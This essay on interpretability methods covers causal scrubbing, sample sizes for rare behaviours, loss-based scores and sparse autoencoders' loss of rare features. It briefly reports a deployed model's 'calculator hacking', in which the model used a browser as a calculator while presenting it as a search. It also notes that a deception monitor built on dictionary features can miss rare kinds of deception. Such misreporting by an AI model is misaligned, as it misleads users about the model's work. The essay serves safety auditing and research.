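Superposition can also make resampling misleading. Suppose one head writes feature A, another writes feature B, and the network stores the two features in opposite directions. Resampling the second head on a text that contains A can introduce B, which cancels A and raises the loss. The second head then appears to matter for texts containing A, although it writes nothing there in the intact model.

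### What a better test can repair

Chan and colleagues would answer some of these objections by making the hypothesis more specific. They used causal scrubbing to study induction in a two-layer model, on tokens for which induction is especially helpful. One early hypothesis recovered 76% of the loss. Looking for what this hypothesis left out, they found that some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. They also found that a head that normally attends to the previous token makes exceptions. In "I've", where the model splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it tends to attend two tokens back.

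Leaving all of these heads intact recovered 91% but explained little about them, so the researchers next tried a more precise account of the heads that attend to copies, which recovered 86%. Adding a simple rule for the other head's exceptions raised this to 89%. The missing loss had led the researchers to behaviours they had not expected, as such a test should. But apostrophes and "a" are very common, and an exception on one token in 100,000 would have left no visible gap to investigate.

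Comparing the models on each input separately prevents gains on some inputs from hiding losses on others, and it would immediately expose the false hypothesis about hard rounds. KL divergence has this advantage because it is never negative. Chan and colleagues compared averages instead, because an input-by-input comparison requires the researcher to explain noise as well, even in a network with random weights. Comparing averages is sensible for explaining why a model performs well. But for a claim that a component *never* does anything else, a few inputs with large differences are the most important part of the result, and seeing them is worth tolerating some noise.

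Contributions that cancel on a single input need a different remedy. Chan and colleagues suggest letting a critic add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. In the induction example, adding the inhibiting head would reduce the predicted total from 10 to 7, showing that the original account was incomplete. They have not solved the case where the critic's description of the computation is incompatible with the researcher's graph.

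Grant and colleagues tried to keep altered activations realistic by adding a penalty that pulls them towards natural activations with the same meaning. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the activations more natural without making the intervention less successful. They say the penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it, and they have no general way to tell which differences from natural activations are harmful. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations and repeating it in several contexts.

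Self-repair is harder to deal with. Measuring a head's direct effect while holding later components fixed prevents them from compensating, but it also leaves out any effect the head has through them. Ablating several heads together can reveal a backup if the researcher includes the right heads.

All these repairs still use only the inputs in the dataset. A critic can object only to omissions that change the score on those inputs, and a comparison of individual inputs can't include a tide table that nobody has sampled. Besides causal scrubbing, Chan and colleagues recommend checking whether an explanation predicts what the model does outside the original distribution and whether it helps someone construct adversarial examples.

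## How samples and average scores hide a rare behaviour

A larger sample is more likely to include a tide table, and the chance is easy to calculate. Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and a researcher examines n independent tokens. Each token has a probability of 1 − p of not showing the behaviour, so the chance that she sees no case at all is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a behaviour occurs on one token in a million and a researcher examines a million tokens, the chance that she sees no case is e^(−1), or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, she needs about 3/p tokens, where p is the behaviour's frequency, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. That is three million tokens here, and 300,000 for a behaviour that occurs on one token in 100,000. If she finds no case in n tokens, she can be 95% confident only that the frequency is below about 3/n.

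Some published tests are small by this standard. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes dictionaries with fewer parameters, measures their effect on a model's loss using 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Even if all 128,000 tokens were independent, a behaviour that occurs on average once in 100,000 tokens would have a 28% chance of not appearing at all. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens, the chance would be 88%.

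A single case may not be enough either, since one odd attention pattern among 300,000 tokens is easy to dismiss as noise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, allowed for this when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. On these assumptions, finding nothing could rule out only misbehaviour that occurs in more than 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000. If one case had been enough and there had been only one kind to find, the limit would have been about one in 230,000. Even the limit of one in 35,000 depends on the audit detecting every kind that appears ten times, and their evidence for its sensitivity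 comes from one fairly common behaviour.

### Clustered text and narrow prompts

These calculations treat tokens as independent, but tokens from the same document are not. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens and each tide table contains 50 cases of the head's rare behaviour. A frequency of one token in 100,000 then means that one document in 5,000 is a tide table. If the researcher takes her 300,000 tokens from 300 whole documents, her chance of missing the behaviour is 94% instead of 5%. She would need about 15,000 documents to reduce it to 5%. Short excerpts from many documents are therefore much better for finding rare behaviour than the same number of tokens from a few long ones.

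Features tend to persist within a document. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that, in two small language models, after a dictionary feature had been active on one token, the model's activations on later tokens stayed more aligned with that feature's direction than usual. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that earlier activations predict a significant part of the activation at a given position. For a behaviour that depends on the subject or format of a text, 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens may therefore provide little more information than 1,000 independent samples.

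Prompts built from a template hide rare behaviour even more. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested an account of how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about John and Mary. They paired each of 1,000 sentences with each of 1,000 others that supplied replacement activations. This gave a million pairs, but they note that the pairs are not independent and suggest counting them as 1,000 samples. The sentences used only eight different objects that one person could give the other. If a component does something unusual only when the object is a weapon, that behaviour never occurs in this set, and adding more sentences with the same template and objects will not reveal it.

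A large and varied sample can also give the wrong frequency if it differs from the conditions in which people use the model. Before GPT-5.4's audit, Williams and colleagues used the model to generate new replies in real conversations with an older model, to estimate how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and relatively little to changes in what users asked.

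### One token in 100,000 and the average loss

Even when a sample includes the rare behaviour, an average can make it invisible. Researchers often summarise a replacement experiment by the share of the loss that it recovers:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_test − L_clean) / (L_baseline − L_clean)

L_clean is the intact model's average loss, L_test is its average loss with the replacement in place, and L_baseline is its average loss after a much more destructive change. A replacement that leaves the loss unchanged scores 100%, and one that raises it as much as the baseline change does scores 0%.

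Suppose the replacement removes a behaviour that occurs on one token in 100,000, and this raises the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats. That is severe enough to reduce the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to about 0.006, but it adds only 5/100,000, or 0.00005 nats, to the average loss. If the baseline is 2 nats worse than the intact model, the score falls by 0.0025 percentage points. The replacement could therefore remove four such behaviours and still score 99.99%, or 400 and still score 99%.

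Reporting more decimal places would not solve the problem, because the average has a sampling error. Suppose the replacement also raises the loss on some ordinary tokens and lowers it on others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. On 128,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average change is about 0.0014 nats, or 28 times the 0.00005-nat effect of losing the rare behaviour. Reducing the standard error to the size of that effect would take 100 million tokens. The researcher would probably see a case of the behaviour in 300,000 tokens, but she would need over 300 times as many before the average began to show its loss.

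### What the baseline does to the score

The score also depends on how much the baseline raises the loss. A replacement that adds 0.02 nats to the loss scores 80% when the baseline adds 0.1 nats and 99% when the baseline adds 2.

Kissane and colleagues scored their dictionaries of attention outputs in GPT-2 Small against a zero-ablation baseline. The scores ranged from 76% in layer 8 to 99% in layer 0. Zeroing an attention layer may do much more damage in some layers than in others, so these percentages alone do not show which dictionary reduces the model's performance most.

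The problem is worse for the residual stream, because setting the whole stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that even a very poor explanation can then score highly. Its largest dictionary, with 16 million directions, scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss was only as good as expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

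One alternative is to report the increase in loss itself, which *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses as its main measure. Zero ablation is still common, and both *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* use it. *SAEBench* calls a good balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for a good dictionary.

A less destructive baseline makes scores more informative, but it does little to help detect rare behaviour. If the gap were 0.1 nats instead of 2, losing the behaviour in the worked case would lower the score by 0.05 percentage points, which is still too little to notice.

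Another useful comparison is with a partly random dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze some parts of its dictionaries at random values, trained the rest, and compared the results with fully trained dictionaries. The fully trained ones explained significantly more of the variation in activations in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better on a causal editing test in only 20. With only three training runs of each kind, the comparisons could have missed some real differences. Even so, a high score means less if a partly random dictionary can come close to it.

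Shuffled labels can make a baseline that is even easier to beat. One study used causal scrubbing to test explanations of a small transformer that judges whether the brackets in a string are balanced. For the baseline, the researchers paired the model's answers with the correct answers for other, randomly chosen strings. The model is almost always right and very confident, so wrongly paired answers produce a very large loss.

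About 26% of the strings were balanced. Assigning every string a 26% probability of being balanced would give a loss of 0.57, which is lower than the loss under some of the researchers' explanations.

| What produces the answers | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Constant guess of 26% | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Model under one partial explanation | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
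| Model under the most detailed explanation | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Model with shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

On this scale, a score of 84% is lower than the 87% that a constant guess gets. The explanations were still informative, since the scrubbed model gave the right answer more often than the constant guess. Its losses were high because it was very confident when it was wrong, and one of the researchers expected that adjusting its confidence would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The researchers shuffled the labels because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, and shuffling shows what happens if those guesses have nothing to do with the string. In a comment on *Causal scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method, one of the method's developers later said that he had thought he knew how to interpret its scores but was "actually … pretty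 confused about this".

### Other ways to score the same experiment

A researcher who records the change on every token can summarise the results in several ways. The table shows these for the behaviour that occurs on one token in 100,000, assuming that losing it changes both the loss and the KL divergence by 5 on each affected token. The last row uses a tide table of 1,000 tokens with 50 cases.

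| Score | Effect of losing the behaviour | What the researcher needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in loss | 0.00005 | A huge sample, and no gains elsewhere to offset the loss |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.00005 | A huge sample, and very little other disturbance |
| 99th percentile of the change | Practically none | A behaviour on about 1% of tokens or more |
| Largest change | Up to 5 | A case in the sample, and few larger changes from other causes |
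| Mean change within the tide table | 0.25 | A tide table, and a reason to score it separately |

The mean change in loss is the weakest of these, because gains can cancel losses. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a program that adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1. The false hypothesis is that this number is irrelevant, so the test replaces it with the last number from another list. In half the cases the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. The error rises to 4 in a quarter of cases and falls to 0 in another quarter. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Much smaller gains could hide a rare behaviour, since an average improvement of 0.00005 nats on ordinary tokens would cancel a loss of 5 nats on one token in 100,000.

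The mean KL divergence avoids such cancellation, but it still averages in every harmless disturbance on ordinary tokens. A replacement that adds a little noise everywhere could easily have a higher mean KL divergence than one that removes the rare behaviour completely but doesn't change predictions on ordinary text.

Percentiles show how bad the worst part of the distribution is, but a behaviour can be too rare to affect them. Even the 99.9th percentile can be unaffected by anything that happens on fewer than one token in 1,000. Higher percentiles also need larger samples. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, if the researcher uses the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with a correspondingly smaller margin and 99.9% confidence takes 31,236. To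 be 95% confident that the largest value in a sample is at least as high as the 99.999th percentile, the researcher needs about 300,000 samples, the same number as for seeing a behaviour that occurs on one token in 100,000.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a circuit, a set of components that supposedly performs a task by itself, by replacing the activations of everything outside it with activations from other inputs. For the sentences about John and Mary, the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model averaged 5.15, but its 99.9th percentile was 10.81 and its maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, a pattern that the mean would not have suggested. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit are inactive in most of the sentences but matter in romantic ones.

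A mean of 5.15 is already poor, so this isn't an example of a good average hiding a bad failure, but the mean alone would not have pointed to romance. The mean may be poor partly because replacements could come from sentences with different objects and places, whereas the original dataset had changed only the names.

Large changes can also have less interesting causes. In another task, the model had to complete the description of a computer program's inputs, and seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement text. That text contained an input called "file", which the circuit then wrongly predicted. In a third task, the model had to complete a year with a later one. The worst cases combined a sentence that allowed very few later years with a replacement that allowed almost all of them, so we would expect a large difference. A researcher who uses the largest change as her score has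 to read the worst cases before concluding that a component has a second function. She may never reach the change on the tide table if noise produces a thousand others as large.

Scoring each document separately takes advantage of the clustering that made the tide table hard to sample. With a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, the average change over 1,000 independent ordinary tokens would have a standard error of about 0.016 nats, so a change of 0.25 nats would stand out. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real standard error would be larger, but the researcher could allow for this by comparing the tide table with other documents of the same length. She would not need to think of tide tables in advance if she ranked all the documents by average change and read the ones at the top. Scores for categories such as recipes, source code and tables would also help if the categories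 were narrow enough. If tide tables made up only one document in a hundred in a category, the category's average change would shrink to 0.0025 nats.

### When an average is the right measure

An average is the right measure of total effect over ordinary use. To find which of two dictionaries harms a model's predictions least overall, a researcher should compare their average losses on a representative sample. A behaviour that contributes 0.00005 nats is unimportant for that purpose, and also for explaining why a model predicts ordinary text well.

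Averages are also appropriate for estimating how often something happens. Williams and colleagues compared simulated conversations with challenging prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulated conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. The simulated conversations predicted better because they represented what users actually ask.

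But the average loss weights errors by their size in nats, which may have little to do with their consequences. A wrong word in a recipe can add as much loss as a wrong word that makes a command delete a company's files. If the second error is catastrophic, it may matter even if it occurs only once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would be unlikely to include such a case. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

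## Why sparse dictionaries lose the rarest features

A complete list of a network's features would avoid the sampling problem, because it would not depend on the rare case turning up in a test. Elhage and colleagues set out this aim in 2022, arguing that such a list would let researchers make claims such as "no feature does this", a step towards showing that the network will never behave in a certain way.

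The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for listing a network's features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used it to find millions of features in Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including some related to lying and deception. The paper cautions that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Any capable model probably has features for lying, so even with a complete list, a researcher would have to work out what each one does. But she can't examine a feature that isn't on the list, and rare features are the most likely to be missing.

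### From an activation to a few directions

To train an SAE, researchers run text through a model and record each token's activation vector x at one place in the model. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through theirs. The autoencoder has a fixed number of slots, and each slot i has a vector e_i for detecting a feature and a vector d_i for writing it back. It processes x in two steps.

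1. The *encoder* computes how active each slot is: f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + c_i), where c_i is a constant. Most of these numbers are zero, so together they form a sparse code.
2. The *decoder* rebuilds the vector from the active slots: x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i, where b is a constant vector.

Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

averaged over tokens, with each d_i scaled to length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its size. Without a limit of this kind, the autoencoder could use thousands of slots for every token, and there would be no reason for any of them to correspond to something a person could name. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K most active slots, setting the rest to zero.

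The unexplained remainder, x − x̂, contains features that have no slot, errors in the strengths of features that do, and anything in the activations that isn't a direction. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million slots. On average, fewer than 300 slots were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to about a third of the variance was therefore unexplained, and any claim about "all features" has to take this remainder into account.

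### What one more slot is worth

Suppose a feature has strength s whenever it is present, and no other direction in the dictionary overlaps with it. If it has no slot, it adds s² to the squared error each time it appears. If a slot points exactly in its direction, the best activation is s − λ/2, which is a little too low because of the penalty, and the loss is lower by (s − λ/2)². If the feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, the slot therefore saves an average of

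p(s − λ/2)²

per token. As long as s is greater than λ/2, this is positive however small p is. With unlimited slots and unlimited training, even a very rare feature would get a slot of its own. But slots are limited, so each feature competes with everything else a slot could do. The table uses s = 6 and λ = 2 for the first two rows and assumes a small saving for the third.

| Use of one more slot | How often it helps | Saving each time | Average saving per token |
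|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the tide-table feature | 1 token in 100,000 | 25 | 0.00025 |
| Represents a feature that is 100 times as common | 1 token in 1,000 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Describes a common feature slightly better | 1 token in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

Describing a common feature slightly better reduces the training loss 40 times as much as representing the tide-table feature for the first time. Common features can therefore use up many of the dictionary's slots. A feature that varies continuously, such as the time of year, could take a series of slots, each covering a narrower range.

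Leaving out the tide-table feature would barely change explained variance or loss recovered. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions, scaled so that the average squared length is also 1,000, explained variance would fall by about 0.00004 percentage points.

### Frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before a dictionary is likely to include it. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports the result in terms of live features, the slots that become active. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a feature for a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million slots were live, so it had a 50% chance of including a concept slightly rarer than one token in 12 million. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number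 of live features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of finding a feature nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

By this rule, the largest dictionary should easily capture the tide-table feature, which occurs on one token in 100,000, but many smaller dictionaries would probably miss it. A dictionary with 16,384 live features would have even odds of capturing a concept that occurs about once in 16,000 tokens. One with 524,288 live features would have even odds at about once in 500,000. Researchers still use both sizes. The rule comes from one layer of one model, though, and other training methods could change it.

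For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the researchers expect a dictionary to need about a billion live features. In a stream of 10,000 dimensions, a dictionary of that size would have 20 trillion weights. It would also need a great deal of training text. The 8 billion tokens used to train the larger dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* would contain such a concept about eight times.

The number of live rare features is uncertain. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens. If tokens were independent, a feature active on one token in 12 million would have a 43% chance of being called dead, and one active on one token in 100 million would have a 90% chance. Some of the 65% of features called dead in the largest dictionary may therefore be working detectors for very rare things, although nobody would expect that to explain most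 of them. Deleting dead features to save memory could remove the rare features a researcher is looking for.

A concept without a slot in the dictionary may still be present in the network, and even in the reconstruction. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. The paper points out that several related features together can refer to a specific concept. For example, "London", "local government" and "the south-east" might together pick out a borough. So a missing feature for a borough does not show that the model lacks knowledge of it, and the same goes for a missing feature related to deception.

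### More slots do not always help

If the number of live features sets the limit, adding slots to the dictionary helps only when the new slots are live. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported that up to 90% of slots could die without countermeasures.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found that slots can also be wasted while they are active. A standard encoder multiplies e_i by x, so a longer activation vector can give a higher score even if its direction matches e_i less closely. Many current models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so the vector's length has little effect on later layers. But length still affects the encoder's scores, and in Naihin and Stambler's experiments many slots became detectors of long vectors. Slots with no counterpart in a dictionary largely unaffected by length were 22 times as active on the quarter of tokens with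 the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest.

In one test, tripling the number of slots in a standard dictionary raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live slots grew by only about 40%. With an encoder that mostly ignored length, the best slot for a named concept identified it with 81% accuracy, against 67% for the standard encoder, and the reconstruction was equally good. The test concepts were fairly ordinary, such as the language of a text, so the result shows that better use of slots uncovers missing content, but not how rare that content can be.

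### Rare features learn slowly

Even if a dictionary has a slot available for a feature, training may end before the dictionary learns it. A slot's direction changes only in response to inputs on which the slot is active, so the average pull on a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's frequency. In the simplest case, with ordinary gradient descent and one isolated feature, the remaining error in its direction after time t is proportional to e^(−ηpt), where η is the learning rate and p is the feature's frequency. A feature that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as long to reach the same accuracy.

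*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to a whole dictionary. If the i-th most common of K features has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least K^a times as long to learn as the fastest. With a million features and a = 1, this ratio is at least a million. Most researchers train SAEs with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by the typical size of its gradients. This helps, but in a simplified analysis the ratio is still at least K^(a/2), or 1,000 in the same example.

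Both bounds assume that the sparse codes are already correct and stay fixed while the directions change. In real training the encoder has to learn at the same time, which can make rare features even harder to learn. If a slot never becomes active on a rare feature, training doesn't move the slot's direction towards that feature.

Vafaii and colleagues propose using a natural gradient to remove the dependence on frequency. A natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the model's predictions about the data, rather than by how far the weights move, as ordinary gradient descent does. Because a rare feature is seldom active, turning its direction changes those predictions very little, so the method allows a larger step. Under idealised conditions the larger step exactly cancels the factor p, and every direction improves at the same rate.

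Even with the cancellation, a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens still appears only about five times in 50 million. An optimiser can take larger steps on those five examples, but it will also respond more strongly to whatever else they happen to contain.

### Tests where the features are known

Researchers can check a dictionary directly on synthetic activations built from directions they have chosen. Vafaii and colleagues used the benchmark SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and gave each dictionary 16,384 slots, so a perfect dictionary would have one slot per feature.

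They scored detection by F1, which is high only if a slot is active on most inputs that contain its feature and rarely on others. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the average F1 for the rarest quarter of features. BeFOND, the researchers' own method, combines natural-gradient learning with a slower, step-by-step encoder. Matching pursuit chooses directions one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. The other three methods are common kinds of SAE.

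| Method | F1, rarest quarter | After retuning | Dead slots | After retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 | 8,092 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1,672 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 | 5,159 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | not tested | 2 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | not applicable | 0 | not applicable |

BeFOND has a large lead, but retuning also has a large effect. The retuned versions included measures against dead slots. In two of them, the researchers regularly reassigned unused slots to whatever the dictionary was failing to reconstruct. This can help the dictionary recover a missing feature, because that feature is part of what it fails to reconstruct. Retuning raised JumpReLU's score on rare features from 0.19 to 0.73, so some of the loss of rare features in ordinary dictionaries comes from avoidable training choices.

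Other comparisons suggest that the learning rule matters too. With natural gradients for both the encoder's steps and the dictionary, the method reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates. Versions that used ordinary gradients for one or both had not reached that score after 100,000. The researchers tuned each version separately, so the learning rule was not the only difference between them.

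Even the rarest features in this benchmark are fairly frequent, however. Feature frequencies range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, or one input in 2,000, so the rarest feature appears about 100,000 times in 200 million training examples. At the tide-table feature's frequency it would appear 2,000 times, and at one in 12 million only about 17 times. An F1 of 0.95 is good evidence that a dictionary can learn features with very unequal frequencies, but little evidence about whether it can learn features with only a handful of examples.

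Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, built 16 synthetic datasets with between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, and with frequencies that ranged from equal to very unequal. Six kinds of SAE generally recovered the directions well when there were few of them and their frequencies were fairly equal. Recovery fell sharply as the number of directions grew and the frequencies became more unequal.

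A large number of features can keep a sparse dictionary from recovering them accurately, even when none is rarer than the rest. When all directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 3,072 of them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the average was 0.18, although each was still active on about one input in 200. In a real network, this problem adds to the difficulty of recovering rare features.

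Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for every input and discouraged directions active on the same input from becoming too similar. Their method recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 datasets. They say it is unclear which of the datasets most resembles real activations, so one can't use these results to estimate what share of a language model's rare features an ordinary SAE misses.

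### Why the encoder struggles with rare features

Sparse dictionaries lose the rarest features partly because a standard encoder computes each slot's activity from a single weighted sum of the activation. If two features overlap, the same evidence can support either one, and a single sum cannot reflect how well the other feature already explains that evidence.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or to a sprinkler. When a reading from the roof is ambiguous, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 29%. When the roof is clearly wet, rain becomes the likely explanation, and the probability falls to 3%, even though the lawn is just as wet. The best single-sum encoder in their example gives 14% and 6% for these two cases. They prove that whenever two directions overlap without being parallel, no encoder of this kind can give the exact probability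 for every input.

Such errors do more damage when the feature is rare. Suppose a slot detects the tide-table feature every time it is present, on one token in 100,000, and fires by mistake on one in 10,000 of the other tokens. The slot is right on 99.99% of tokens, but about ten of every eleven of its activations are false. A researcher who reads a random sample of these activations will probably conclude that the slot has no clear meaning. Raising the threshold removes false activations, but it also removes real ones if the feature is sometimes weak.

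Step-by-step encoders reduce these errors by letting the features compete to explain the input, but they take longer. The current version of BeFOND takes about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK, which makes it harder to use for the very large dictionaries that rare features require.

### Features that merge, split or disappear into others

A dictionary with slots in the right region can still divide the features wrongly. Suppose railway timetables are common and tide tables are rare, the two never occur together, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If only one slot is available, it will point almost exactly in the timetable direction, because timetables account for nearly all the reduction in training loss. The slot is still active on a tide table, at roughly 80% of its usual strength, and captures about 64% of the tide-table feature's squared length. The rare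 feature has merged into the common one, and someone reading the slot's strongest examples would find only timetables.

With more slots, the opposite can happen. Suppose a network has two anti-correlated sets of ten features, like those in the 2022 toy models. One set represents the type of table and the other its language, and every table activates one feature from each. The natural list has 20 entries, with two active on each table. But a dictionary could have 100 entries, such as "tide table in French", with only one active on each table.

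The penalty favours the longer list. If both features have strength 1 and lie at right angles, reconstructing their sum takes a total activity of about 2 with two separate slots, but only √2, or about 1.41, with a single slot for the combination. The 100 combinations use five times as many slots as the separate features, and if all are equally common, each is ten times rarer than the features it is made of. A combination that never occurred in training gets no slot, even though the network may represent both of its parts well.

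Feature absorption is a related problem that can hide exceptions. Suppose one slot detects tables and another detects tide tables. Every tide table is a table, so both slots should be active on it. But the penalty is lower if the tide-table slot's direction also includes the "table" part and the general slot stays silent. The tide-table slot has then absorbed part of the table feature. The general slot looks like a table detector and is active on nearly every table, but it misses the rare tide tables.

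Such a gap could easily mislead a researcher. If she tests whether an attention head responds to tables by checking the inputs on which the table slot is active, she will miss the tide tables. A monitor that raises an alarm when a "deception" slot is active could likewise miss a rare, specific kind of deception that has its own slot.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting and absorption among the documented failures of SAEs. It also notes that a dictionary can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several.

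### High scores with nearly random directions

Evidence from random baselines suggests that even a good score does not show that a dictionary is close to complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones, also tested dictionaries whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. Shi and colleagues report that these scored close to fully trained dictionaries on several evaluations, including how well a verbal description predicts when a slot is active and how editing a direction changes the model's output.

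Fixed random directions can match a network's features only by luck. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with any given feature. Directions allowed to move a little during training can get closer, and the encoder can learn to use even poor directions effectively. Scores of this kind are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features, and weaker evidence still that it contains all of them, though the result doesn't show that trained dictionaries contain nothing real.

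Training a second dictionary from a different random start is a more useful check. In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, the methods and settings that produced more similar directions across two runs also produced more accurate ones, with a correlation of 0.90. This result applies to whole dictionaries, so two runs could still agree on the common features and both miss the same rare ones. But a rare direction that appears in both runs is less likely to be an accident of training.

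### What dictionaries can still find

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has named in advance. It discusses two large evaluations from 2025, in which SAEs did no better than simple methods at detecting concepts the researchers supplied or steering a model towards them. Someone who already suspects that a head responds to tide tables can collect some and train a simple classifier on the head's outputs, without a dictionary. If she has no idea what else the head might do, she has no concept to train a classifier on, but a dictionary gives her a list of candidates to read.

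The Hebrew feature is a good example, since no list of neurons would have suggested it. Finding it did not require a complete dictionary, and looking for unknown behaviour seldom does. A dictionary with only half of a head's rare functions may still reveal one worth worrying about, though it cannot prove that the head has no others.

Researchers can also change which features are rare by choosing the training text. In the harbour office's archive, where the tide-table behaviour occurs on one token in 50, a slot for it saves 0.5 per token instead of 0.00025. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, even a very small dictionary would probably include it. Peng and colleagues describe dictionaries trained on particular collections of text, including one trained on speeches in the US Congress that has directions for postal reform, the debt ceiling and North Dakota. These examples show that the directions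 reflect the collection, but not how many of those directions a general dictionary would have missed. The clearest measured gains on rare features so far come from better training on synthetic data.

Training only on narrow text can also lose features. If every document in the archive is a tide table, the feature "this is a tide table" is always present, and training will put it into the constant vector b instead of giving it a slot. Features that always occur together in the archive may also merge. Mixing the archive with ordinary text avoids the first problem and reduces the second, as long as tide tables remain a large enough share. A researcher can do this without knowing what the head does with a tide table, but she needs some reason to include tide tables in the mixture.

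## How to look for rare behaviour without waiting for it

With the methods described so far, a researcher could find the tide-table behaviour only if tide tables turned up in her sample or she had a reason to collect them. She can rely less on luck by making the rare event artificially common and correcting for it afterwards, working out from the weights what the network would do, searching for an input that triggers the behaviour, or training a network whose components overlap less. None of these approaches can yet rule out rare behaviour in a large language model, but some detect events that plain sampling would miss.

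### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Low-probability estimation aims to estimate how often a precisely defined event, such as a model's top prediction being a line break, happens over a given input distribution. It is meant for events so rare that a sample of practical size would probably contain none.

A model might misbehave only when three particular words appear at three particular positions. If each word has an independent chance of one in 1,000, the misbehaviour has a probability of one in a billion. Importance sampling draws texts from an altered distribution q instead of the original distribution p. If each of the three words independently appears half the time under q, one text in eight triggers the misbehaviour. To estimate the original probability, the researcher gives each text x that triggers the misbehaviour a weight of p(x)/q(x), counts every other text as zero,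 and averages over all the texts.

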